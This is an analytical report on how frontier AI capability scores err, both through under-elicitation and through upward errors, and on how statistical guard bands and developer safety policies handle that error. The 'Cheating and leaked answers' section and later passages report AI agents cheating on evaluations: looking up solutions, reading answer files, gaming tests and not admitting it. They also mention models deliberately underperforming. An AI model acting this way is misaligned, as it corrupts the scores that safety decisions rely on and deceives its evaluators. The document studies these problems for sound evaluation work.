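*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured the effect of inference budget on six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct and five without. The models could resubmit almost without limit, and on most benchmarks a run counted as a success if any submission was correct.

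The table compares the typical budget in published evaluations with the study's larger budget. The last column shows the mean gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical and larger budget, in tokens | Mean gain, in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 3.5 |
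| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.03 |

(The ± figures look like standard deviations across models. Some are too large to be standard errors, because a gain on a cumulative curve cannot be negative.)

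TerminalBench and HealthBench both gain about a point or less. The HealthBench budget doubled more than nine times with almost no effect, whereas the TerminalBench budget grew by less than half a doubling and all six models were still improving when it ran out. *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. Scores measured at 1 million tokens therefore fall much further short than scores measured at 7 million, for the same model and tasks.

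Models solve some tasks only with very large token budgets. In AISI's suite of 71 short cyber tasks, around 8 percent needed at least 10 million tokens. The institute's simulated network attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Repeated attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also compared a model's first submission with its best result in the same run. The average gain was 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, about 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points if the model learned whether its answer was right and 9.3 if it did not.

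When the same total budget was split into ten separate runs, and a task counted as solved if any run solved it, scores rose by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 on the other three benchmarks.

Such gains reduce the shortfall only if somebody can tell which answer is right. A programmer can run the tests on ten candidate repairs and keep the one that works. A patient with ten pieces of medical advice usually can't. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench. Counting any success also rewards luck. A model that guesses among four options has a 94 percent chance of including the right one in ten independent tries. (The study left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam.)

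### Tools and scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The first was a loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second gave the roles of planner, actor and rater to separate copies of the model. The third had the model write a full plan before executing it. Each of five models attempted every question three times with each scaffold, which produced 5,907 completed runs.

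The second set of results comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the findings of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's developers, compares their scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The post mentions no repeated runs.

| Model and benchmark | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold | Gain, in points | Share of failures removed |
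|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, GAIA level 2 | 56% | 84% | 28 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA level 2 | 69% | 86% | 17 | 55% |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA level 2 | 76% | 82% | 6 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 42% | 78% | 36 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, CORE-Bench | 44% | 62% | 18 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, CORE-Bench | 33% | 47% | 14 | 21% |

These figures are in the same range as an older result that Starace quotes, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of software repairs rose from 33 to 62.2 percent.

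The GAIA figures need some discounting. The figure for Opus 4.7 leaves out runs affected by a software fault at the provider; if those count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The plain loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the comparison mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. Finally, the gap between the best and worst of three scores can never be negative, so noise tends to widen it. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the best score would still exceed the worst by about 4 points on average. Much of the 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 could therefore be noise.

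Which scaffold is stronger also depends on the model. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code beat the developers' scaffold for three models, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex beat its own simpler scaffolds on software tasks and found no clear advantage (METR, 2026). Across repeated resamples of the results, Claude Code came out ahead for Opus 4.5 in 50.7 percent of samples, and Codex came out ahead for GPT-5 in 14.5 percent.

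The same model, Opus 4.5, gained 36 points from Claude Code in one study and almost nothing in another. The studies used different tasks and different starting setups. The CORE-Bench developers suspect that detailed instructions written for weaker models had begun to hinder stronger ones, or that Anthropic had tuned Opus 4.5 to work with Claude Code. METR's plain loop may have had no comparable fault. A measured gain depends on how bad the first setup was, so an evaluator who applies another laboratory's gain is assuming a similar baseline.

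### Gains for newer models

One might expect better models to need less help. The evidence on this conflicts, and the answer depends on the kind of help.

Newer models gain more from long runs. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of current frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The newer models gained far more hours, though the proportional gains were similar (about sixfold and sevenfold). Across models released over a year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

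In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, splitting the budget into ten separate runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap was 25 points for Claude Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), in which strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, finds that the room for gains shrinks as the weaker model improves. Builders then have to apply scaffolds more selectively to avoid breaking behaviour that was already correct.

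Limited room for improvement explains part of this, since a model that already scores 83 percent cannot gain 28 points. But it cannot explain all of it, because HealthBench scores had plenty of room and barely rose with larger budgets. Task difficulty seems to predict the shortfall in a new test better than the model's release date does. A σ estimated from last year's models could be too small if the new benchmark is harder.

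### From measured gains to a distribution for B

The earlier method for learning σ from past cases can be applied to the results of McFadyen and colleagues if a routine test at the typical budget is treated as a random draw from their five benchmarks and six models. If their ± figures are standard deviations, the root mean square gain is about 10 points. With that gain as σ, a half-normal would give the reading of 50 a one-sided 95 percent upper limit of 70.5 and a 34 percent chance of a true value above 60.

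But a single half-normal fits these gains poorly, because three benchmarks gained about a point or less and two gained about 12. For the first group, a true value above 60 would require an extremely large random error. For the second group, the standard deviation across models is nearly as large as the mean, so the gains resemble an exponential distribution more than a half-normal. An exponential with a mean of 11.8 points gives a 44 percent chance that θ is above 60. Weighting the groups three to two gives 18 percent, which is about half the half-normal's figure but wrong for both groups. An evaluator who knows which group a benchmark resembles should use that group's distribution alone.

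The last column of the scaffold table offers a different form. If better elicitation removes a fraction r of the failures, then

B = r × (100 − x)

apart from random error. This keeps θ at or below 100, which the simple additive model did not do for readings near the cap. For a reading of 50, removing 25 percent of the failures adds 12.5 points and removing 64 percent adds 32. Both are far above the mean of 4.8 in the running example. People write papers and posts about large gaps more readily than about small ones, however, and METR's null result is a reminder of what such a table may leave out.

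Even a fair sample of genuine gains would understate the shortfalls, because scores on the stronger test are also below the model's true ability. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold for all tasks. All ten models on the short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. None of these comparisons included fine-tuning for the task, although fine-tuning has revealed hidden abilities in other experiments. If a model deliberately performed below its ability, that would add a shortfall that better prompts and larger budgets might not reduce.

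*Frontier Lag* illustrates how several weak settings could compound. If nine settings each retain 95 percent of the performance and their effects are independent, the model shows only 63 percent of what it can do, and a score of 50 corresponds to a true value of 79. The audit's own example uses published scores for some of its factors, but four of them also involve a switch to a different model, so it does not measure B. Its main result, a median lag of 10.45 points on a capability index, concerns the age and tier of the models researchers tested rather than elicitation.

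The audit also found that only 21.2 percent of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Readers of the other papers cannot tell which shortfall distribution to apply.

### Cheating and leaked answers

A model can also score points without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking challenges under three different prompts. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. Excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate under the standard prompt by 15.4 points, from 41.5 to 26.1 percent. Strict instructions lowered the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent but raised it for four models.

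Older logs show much smaller effects. In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, reviewed runs on 498 software repair tasks. It found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of them by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the fault, which added one percentage point to its score. On 40 hacking challenges, it found that GPT-5 had successfully used online solutions three times and o3 once. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successful cheating.

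The cheating rate also varies between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among its newest reports, the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These differences suggest that one distribution of upward errors will not fit all models. The rates do not measure how many points cheating adds to a score, because some cheating fails and some replaces a solution that the model could have found honestly.

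A cheated pass, like a crashed run, doesn't show whether the model would have solved the task honestly. In Kouremetis's data, the average honest score could therefore be anywhere from 26.1 to 41.5 percent. Excluding the cheated passes gives 30.9 percent.

On long tasks, how evaluators score cheating can largely determine the result. In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when METR discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

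Leaked test items are harder to find, because a model that remembers an answer from its training data leaves no suspicious action in the record. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems. Starace has the same worry about GAIA, whose validation answers are public, but is partly reassured by the scaffold's large effect on scores, since memorised answers should not depend on the scaffold. However, memorised answers could add the same number of points under every scaffold, which would leave the gaps between scaffolds unchanged. Neither study estimates how many points leaks added.

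### Grading errors in both directions

Lenient grading raises scores, and the CORE-Bench developers mention that another benchmark, TauBench, counted empty responses as successes. Errors in their own benchmark lowered scores instead. Opus 4.5's score rose from 78 to 95 percent after they corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed a ninth that was impossible. Some tasks had been ambiguous, and the grader had penalised tiny rounding differences in others.

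Nobody noticed the harsh grading while the best models scored around 20 percent, because a grader can wrongly reject an answer only if it is correct. Harsh grading therefore lowers a strong model's score by more points than a weak model's.

Harsh grading is part of B in the equation, but no prompt or budget can remove it. Lenient grading, like cheating, is an upward error. If evaluators review only the failures, every correction raises the score, and reviewing only the passes has the opposite effect.

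### An equation with two errors

The simplest repair is to add an upward error A, which is also never negative:

x = θ − B + A + random error

Solving for θ gives x + B − A, minus the random error. The expected true value is the reading plus the mean of B minus the mean of A. The variances of A and B still add if they are independent, so an upward error that moves the estimate back towards the reading also makes it less certain.

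The next table applies this to the reading of 50, with u = 3, a flat prior on θ and a half-normal shortfall with σ = 6. The upward error is also half-normal, with its own scale.

| Scale of the upward error | Expected θ | Equal-tailed 95 percent interval | θ below 50 | θ above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upward error | 54.8 | 46.6 to 65.0 | 15% | 13.6% |
| 3 points | 52.4 | 43.3 to 63.1 | 33% | 7.3% |
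| 6 points | 50.0 | 38.2 to 61.8 | 50% | 4.7% |

An upward error with a mean of only 2.4 points halves the chance that the true value is above 60 and more than doubles the chance that it is below the reading. When the upward and downward errors have the same distribution, the asymmetry disappears. A plus-or-minus interval around the uncorrected reading then has the right shape, but it has to be about twice as long as random error alone would require.

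The two errors are probably not independent. Internet access lets a model look up documentation, which reduces B, but also lets it look up the answer, which increases A. More attempts and longer runs likewise give the model more chances to find both honest solutions and loopholes. Part of a measured elicitation gain may therefore be a rise in A, and adding the whole gain to a score to correct for a real shortfall could include points the model obtained by cheating.

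Evaluators can remove much of A by reading the transcripts of each run. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability scores, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. It expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

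The strict policy counts every cheated pass as a failure. If 5 of the 50 points came from cheating, the reading becomes 45 and A drops to about zero, apart from leaks and lenient grading. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, which adds to the shortfall, so a σ that suited the unaudited score is too small for the audited one. A one-sided error is a reasonable approximation for a score audited this way on private questions with a checked answer key, but not for a raw score from an agent with internet access, where the evaluator needs a distribution for A as well as for B.

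## Which interval serves a one-sided threshold decision

Once evaluators have removed cheated passes and leaked questions from a score, they can go back to the one-sided model and ask whether a reading of 50 shows that the true value is below 60. Only the upper end of the interval matters for that claim, because a true value of 40 would be as acceptable as one of 50. The methods differ most at the lower end, so their largest differences don't affect the decision.

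The table lists the upper limits for the half-normal shortfall (σ = 6, u = 3) and the probability that the true value is above each.

| Method | Upper limit | Chance that θ is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Random error only, shortfall ignored | 55.9 | 38% |
| Symmetric widening, root mean square | 63.1 | 5.0% |
| One-sided Monte Carlo limit | 63.1 | 5.0% |
| Corrected reading, symmetric interval | 64.0 | 3.7% |
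| Symmetric widening, bias added linearly | 64.0 | 3.7% |
| Equal-tailed Monte Carlo interval | 65.0 | 2.5% |

At a reading of 50, only the first method puts the model below 60, and its limit is far too low if the assumed shortfall is even roughly right. At a reading of 45.5, the other five methods would lead to different decisions, because their limits are 58.6, 59.5 and 60.5.

### Why the symmetric interval is less cautious here

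The equal-tailed interval, which is designed to reach further upwards, ends higher than the widened one because it leaves less probability above its upper end, not because of its shape. Both are 95 percent intervals, but practically all of the 5 percent outside the widened interval lies above it, compared with only half for the equal-tailed interval. For a claim about high values, the upper end of the widened interval therefore works as a one-sided 95 percent limit, while that of the equal-tailed interval is a one-sided 97.5 percent limit.

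The two methods give the same upper limit when they leave the same probability in the upper tail. An equal-tailed 90 percent interval leaves 5 percent there and ends at 63.1, while a widened 97.5 percent interval, 50 ± 15.0, leaves 2.5 percent and ends at 65.0. The 1.9-point gap comes entirely from this difference in tail probability.

This exact agreement holds only for a single half-normal shortfall. For the uniform shortfall from 0 to 12, the widened interval ends at 64.8, compared with 64.7 for the equal-tailed interval and 63.5 for the one-sided limit. If the evaluator mirrors several shortfalls one by one, far more than 5 percent of the probability can be above the widened interval. A reader who sees only "95 percent, symmetric" can't tell which of these cases applies.

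It is safer to choose the upper-tail probability first and then report the corresponding one-sided limit, because an evaluator who reports "the 95 percent interval" also chooses an upper-tail probability, perhaps without noticing.

### The claim that a capability is at least some level

Some decisions need evidence in the other direction. A company that wants to use a model to check other models' work, for example, may need to show that its true score is at least some minimum. Only the lower limit matters then, and the ranking changes:

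- Symmetric widening, root mean square: 36.9
- Random error only, one-sided: 45.1
- Corrected reading, symmetric interval: 45.6
- Equal-tailed Monte Carlo interval: 46.6
- One-sided Monte Carlo limit: 47.8

The lower end of the widened interval is almost ten points below that of the equal-tailed one because it allows for a large upward error that nobody believes occurs. To show that the true value is at least 60, an evaluator would need a reading of 73.1 with the widened interval but only 63.4 with the equal-tailed one.

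The Monte Carlo limits are higher partly because they include an adjustment for the assumed shortfall. If the prompt was perfect, the true value is below the equal-tailed interval in 13 percent of repetitions. The limit of 45.1 comes from random error alone and is valid for a shortfall of any size. It is only 1.5 points lower than the equal-tailed limit, so it is the better choice for a claim of this kind. But it depends on there being no upward errors, and a few undetected cheated passes would make it too high.

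### Acceptance limits and guard bands

Factories and regulators have long had to decide whether a quantity is within a limit when the measurement is uncertain. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide to conformity assessment, sets out rules for this. It distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value and is 60 here, from the acceptance limit, which the evaluator compares with the measured value. The gap between the two limits is the guard band.

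The guide's third main concept is the conformance probability, the probability that the true value is within the permitted range, given the measurement. For a single upper limit, it equals one minus the exceedance probability. The reading of 50 has an exceedance probability of 13.6 percent, so its conformance probability is 86.4 percent.

"Simple acceptance" uses no guard band, so any reading up to 60 passes. JCGM notes that the chance of a wrong decision can then be as high as 50 percent, if the distribution is symmetric and the measured value is at the limit. An uncorrected shortfall makes this worse, and after a reading of exactly 60 the true value has an 85 percent chance of being above the limit.

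"Guarded acceptance" sets the acceptance limit below the tolerance limit. For the test score, the evaluator can require that the upper limit be no higher than 60. Each method in the first table places its upper limit at a fixed distance above the reading, so the highest passing reading is 60 minus that distance:

- With the one-sided limit or root-mean-square widening: 60 − 1.96 × √(3² + 6²) = 46.9
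- With the corrected reading: 60 − 4.8 − 9.2 = 46.0
- With the equal-tailed interval: 60 − 2.24 × √(3² + 6²) = 45.0

The guard bands are therefore 13.1, 14.0 and 15.0 points wide. An evaluator who ignored the shortfall would use a guard band of 5.9 points and pass readings up to 54.1.

A common guard band in industry is twice the standard uncertainty, which JCGM describes as the default in ISO 14253-1. Applying this default to a test score is risky because the JCGM guide assumes that measurers have already corrected for all recognised significant systematic effects. An evaluator who skipped that correction and subtracted twice the random uncertainty would accept raw scores up to 54, almost the same limit as under the rule that ignores the shortfall.

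The other problem is that JCGM assumes a normal distribution when it puts the chance of accepting an item over the limit at no more than 2.3 percent. With the correction included, the combined standard uncertainty is 4.70, so the default guard band allows corrected values up to 50.6, or raw readings up to 45.8. With the half-normal shortfall, the probability of exceeding the limit at that reading is 3.4 percent, about one and a half times the normal figure. Skewness has hardly any effect nearer the centre of the distribution. For a reading of 50, the normal formula gives 13.4 percent and the exact calculation gives 13.6 percent.

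### Deciding from the probability itself

JCGM also explains what can be concluded from an interval alone. If a 95 percent interval lies wholly below the upper limit, the conformance probability is at least 95 percent. If part of the interval extends above the limit, no definite conclusion is possible without the distribution. The 95 percent minimum is the exact conformance probability for the widened interval at its acceptance limit, but it understates the equal-tailed interval's 97.5 percent.

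Someone who has the distribution can skip the interval and calculate the conformance probability directly. JCGM calls the distribution more informative than an interval for this reason. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British accreditation body for laboratories, includes worked rules of this kind, in which an item passes if the probability of false acceptance does not exceed a stated maximum.

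*GUM-based Decisional Criteria to Make Decisions in Presence of Measurement Uncertainty* (Morello, 2020) also bases the decision on the probability that the quantity is over the limit. Morello criticises the 2012 guide as too complex and says it neglects warning and alert limits, such as those for pollution, because it concentrates on whether products conform. Morello's criteria are easy to apply, but the main distributions they use (normal, uniform and triangular) are symmetric and centred on the measured value. An evaluator would have to replace these with the asymmetric distribution of θ before applying the same idea to an uncorrected test score.

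In the running example, the probability that the true value exceeds 60 is 13.6 percent, assuming σ = 6. Reporting this probability directly gives a decision-maker more information than an upper limit of 63.1 or 65.0, which shows only that the probability is above some fixed figure. It also removes the need to choose between equal-tailed and shortest intervals.

### How often each rule passes a model it should fail

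If the true value is 60, the model should not pass. The next table shows how often it would pass anyway for three fixed shortfalls. The last column averages over all shortfalls, weighted by the half-normal distribution.

| Rule | Highest passing reading | Shortfall 6 | Shortfall 12 | Shortfall 18 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 54.1 | 52% | 98% | over 99.9% | 38% |
| Upper limit 63.1 | 46.9 | 0.9% | 35% | 95% | 5.0% |
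| Upper limit 64.0 | 46.0 | 0.4% | 25% | 91% | 3.7% |
| Upper limit 65.0 | 45.0 | 0.1% | 16% | 84% | 2.5% |

(The names of the last three rules refer to the limits for a reading of 50.)

With a shortfall of 12, the readings scatter around a mean of 48 with a standard deviation of 3. A cutoff of 46.9 is 0.38 standard deviations below the mean, so 35 percent of readings are low enough to pass. A cutoff of 45.0 is 1.01 standard deviations below the mean, so 16 percent pass. Both figures are far above the stated 5 and 2.5 percent because the stated rates are averages over many shortfalls, most much smaller than 12.

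Adding questions can make this problem worse. With four times as many, u falls to 1.5 and the first acceptance limit rises from 46.9 to 47.9, just below the average reading of 48. The false-pass rate rises from 35 to 47 percent. With unlimited questions, the limit is 48.2 and a model with this shortfall always passes. Under the equal-tailed rule, the false-pass rate instead falls to 11 percent and then to zero, because the limit never rises above 46.6. With unlimited questions, no random error remains, and both rules depend entirely on the assumed range of shortfalls.

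Stricter rules also fail more models that should pass. For a true value of 50, averaged over the half-normal shortfalls, the 46.9 rule wrongly fails 39 percent of models and the 45.0 rule wrongly fails 55 percent. JCGM calls the probability of false acceptance the consumer's risk and the probability of false rejection the producer's risk. Moving the acceptance limit to reduce one risk generally increases the other.

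The number of mistakes in practice depends on the items being tested. JCGM illustrates this with a ball bearing manufacturer. Each bearing's unwanted sideways motion must be below 2 micrometres, and 4.2 percent of the bearings do not meet this requirement. The manufacturer wants only 0.1 percent of its output to be bad bearings that pass the test. With a measurement uncertainty of 0.25 micrometres, this requires an acceptance limit of about 1.7 micrometres. At that limit, the test also rejects good bearings amounting to about 7.5 percent of production.

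A laboratory that tests many AI models can do the same calculation. Suppose the models' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 5, and their shortfalls follow the half-normal. Out of 100 models, 16 are above the threshold of 60 and 84 are below it. With an acceptance limit of 46.9, about 30 models pass, on average including fewer than one above the threshold, but 54 of the 84 acceptable models fail. With a limit of 45.0, about 22 pass and 62 of the acceptable ones fail. Both limits give good protection, but mostly because they fail most models.

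A laboratory that trusted these figures for its models could use them as a prior and pass readings up to about 49 with the same 5 percent exceedance probability. But if the figures came from tests with the same clumsy prompts, the higher cutoff would be falsely reassuring.

### What the two mistakes cost

Whether a probability is low enough depends on the consequences of being wrong, so nothing in the measurement itself justifies a limit of 5 or 2.5 percent. The simplest way to account for those consequences is to compare expected costs.

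Let p be the exceedance probability. Let a false pass (releasing a model above the threshold without the extra safeguards) cost R times as much as a false alarm (adding safeguards to a model that did not need them). Passing the model has an expected cost of pR, and failing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Passing is cheaper when

p < 1/(1 + R)

| Cost of a false pass, relative to a false alarm | Highest acceptable p | Highest passing reading |
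|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 51.4 |
| 19 | 5% | 46.9 |
| 39 | 2.5% | 45.0 |
| 99 | 1% | 42.7 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 37.9 |

An evaluator who uses the 95 percent one-sided limit therefore acts as if a false pass were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With the equal-tailed interval, the implied ratio is 39. For the reading of 50, passing is the better choice only if a false pass is less than about 6.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would choose a ratio that low for harms such as help with a biological weapon.

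The last rows depend on the far tail of the half-normal, where there is hardly any evidence. An evaluator who wants an exceedance probability of 0.1 percent needs to know how often shortfalls exceed 20 points, and measured elicitation gains have sometimes been that large. A very strict limit calculated from σ = 6 may give much less protection than its probability implies.

The formula also treats all false passes as equally bad. A model at 61 is probably only slightly more dangerous than one at 59, while a model at 80 may be much more dangerous. If the harm grows with the distance above the threshold, the evaluator should average that harm over the whole distribution of θ. Two distributions with nearly the same exceedance probability, such as those for independent and fully dependent shortfalls, can then lead to different decisions.

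JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, which seems right. The evaluator should supply p and the assumptions behind it, while the person responsible for the decision should supply R, preferably before seeing the score.

Guarded rejection sets the acceptance limit beyond the tolerance limit, so that people act only on clear evidence of a violation. JCGM gives the example of a police radar with a relative standard uncertainty of 2 percent. Where the speed limit is 100 km/h, a driver should get a ticket only for a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more, when the probability that the driver was speeding is at least 99.9 percent.

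Demanding equally clear evidence before requiring safeguards would treat a false alarm as the worse mistake. With the equal-tailed interval, a reading must be at least 63.4 to show that the true value is above 60, and 45.0 or lower to show that it is below. Readings in between, a range of more than 18 points, establish neither, so the policy has to specify whether those readings require safeguards.

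JCGM also mentions a third option besides accepting and rejecting, which is to measure again. Quadrupling the number of questions raises the acceptance limit only from 46.9 to 47.9, while improving the elicitation enough to justify σ = 3 raises it to 51.7. Better elicitation will probably raise the reading as well, so the model isn't guaranteed to pass, but the range of inconclusive readings shrinks.

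### How AI developers allow for under-elicitation

The companies that build the most capable models publish policies that call for extra safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Most of these thresholds describe something a model can do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon, rather than a score on a single test. The developers recognise that tests can miss abilities, but they allow for this mainly through effort and judgement.

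Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer". The buffer's stated purpose is to cover progress between assessments, not the error in a test that underestimates capability today, though it resembles a guard band. To cover both, a single margin must be at least as wide as their sum.

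In the running example, suppose the alert threshold is 50 and a model scores exactly 50. The chance that its ability is already above 60 is 13.6 percent. If its ability grows by 5 points before the next assessment, that chance rises to about 45 percent. The ten-point buffer covers the growth alone, but not the growth combined with a shortfall of more than 5 points.

Google also tries to reduce the shortfall by using suitable scaffolding and computing time in its tests. It acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting capabilities, and that evaluations should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups to try much harder than its own staff. It can therefore also use its own progress in accelerating that research as evidence. This is a reasonable argument for a small shortfall in one domain.

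The 2026 version of the framework adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which are set below the critical levels and trigger proportionate safeguards for lesser risks. They do not correct for measurement error, because a measurement that underestimates the true capability can miss a lower level just as it can miss a higher one.

When a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it far from the critical level, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was a poor guess, but it lets Google revise the acceptance limit after seeing the result. JCGM, by contrast, describes a decision rule that people typically set and state beforehand. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the continued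 reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer for further scaling and specified that evaluators use 1 percent of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements to match the effort expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect performance. A past edition of the policy also allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, without specifying a distance.

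Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 edition) contains no numerical margin for test scores and no coverage interval. The reasons given in its change log are that specific methods may become outdated and that the science of evaluation is not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer, though the company still considers such predictions an aspirational goal. The policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, and it commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

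The evidence on measured shortfalls supports part of this reasoning. A fixed buffer that suited one benchmark would be far too small for another where better tools or larger budgets add 20 or 30 points. But without a fixed number, someone still has to judge whether a model is far enough from a threshold, and readers can challenge that judgement more easily when it is stated as "σ = 6" than as "sufficiently far away".

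Under-elicitation has also occurred in practice. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from a site that tracks company policies, quotes Anthropic admitting that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. In one domain, the company had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, and a guard band helps only if the tests can show that a model is outside it.

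OpenAI comes closest to a one-sided upper limit. For models that might deliberately underperform in tests, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) proposes either elicitation that overcomes this or "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored otherwise. The upper end of the interval is the right one for a safety decision, but the proposal specifies neither a probability nor a method for calculating the bound. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound.

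A threshold decision can follow the logic of guarded acceptance without the calculations. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. The conclusion rested on internal evaluations and expert assessments, and the announcement gave no probability. An evaluator would say "cannot rule out" when the upper limit is above the threshold, even if the best estimate is below it.

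METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, has a simple version of an acceptance limit. Developers set trigger scores conservatively "to err on the side of safety" and try several scaffolds to avoid underestimating their models. This is practical for a small company because anyone can compare a benchmark score with a published trigger. Developers could make the guard band explicit by also stating the true capability the trigger is meant to protect against and the shortfall in measured capability it allows for.

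AISI, a government evaluator, treats a model's score as a lower bound while the model is still improving with a larger budget. This gives the direction of the error but no upper limit. NIST advises measurement laboratories to keep an uncorrected bias and its uncertainty available as separate components, and this advice would also suit AI scores.

None of these approaches uses an asymmetric coverage interval or states a probability that the true capability is above the threshold. A developer could state this probability and still use qualitative judgement. It would publish the raw score, the assumed distribution of the shortfall, the resulting exceedance probability, and the highest probability it was willing to accept. Outside experts who thought the elicitation was worse than the developer assumed could then recalculate the probability and see whether the decision would change.
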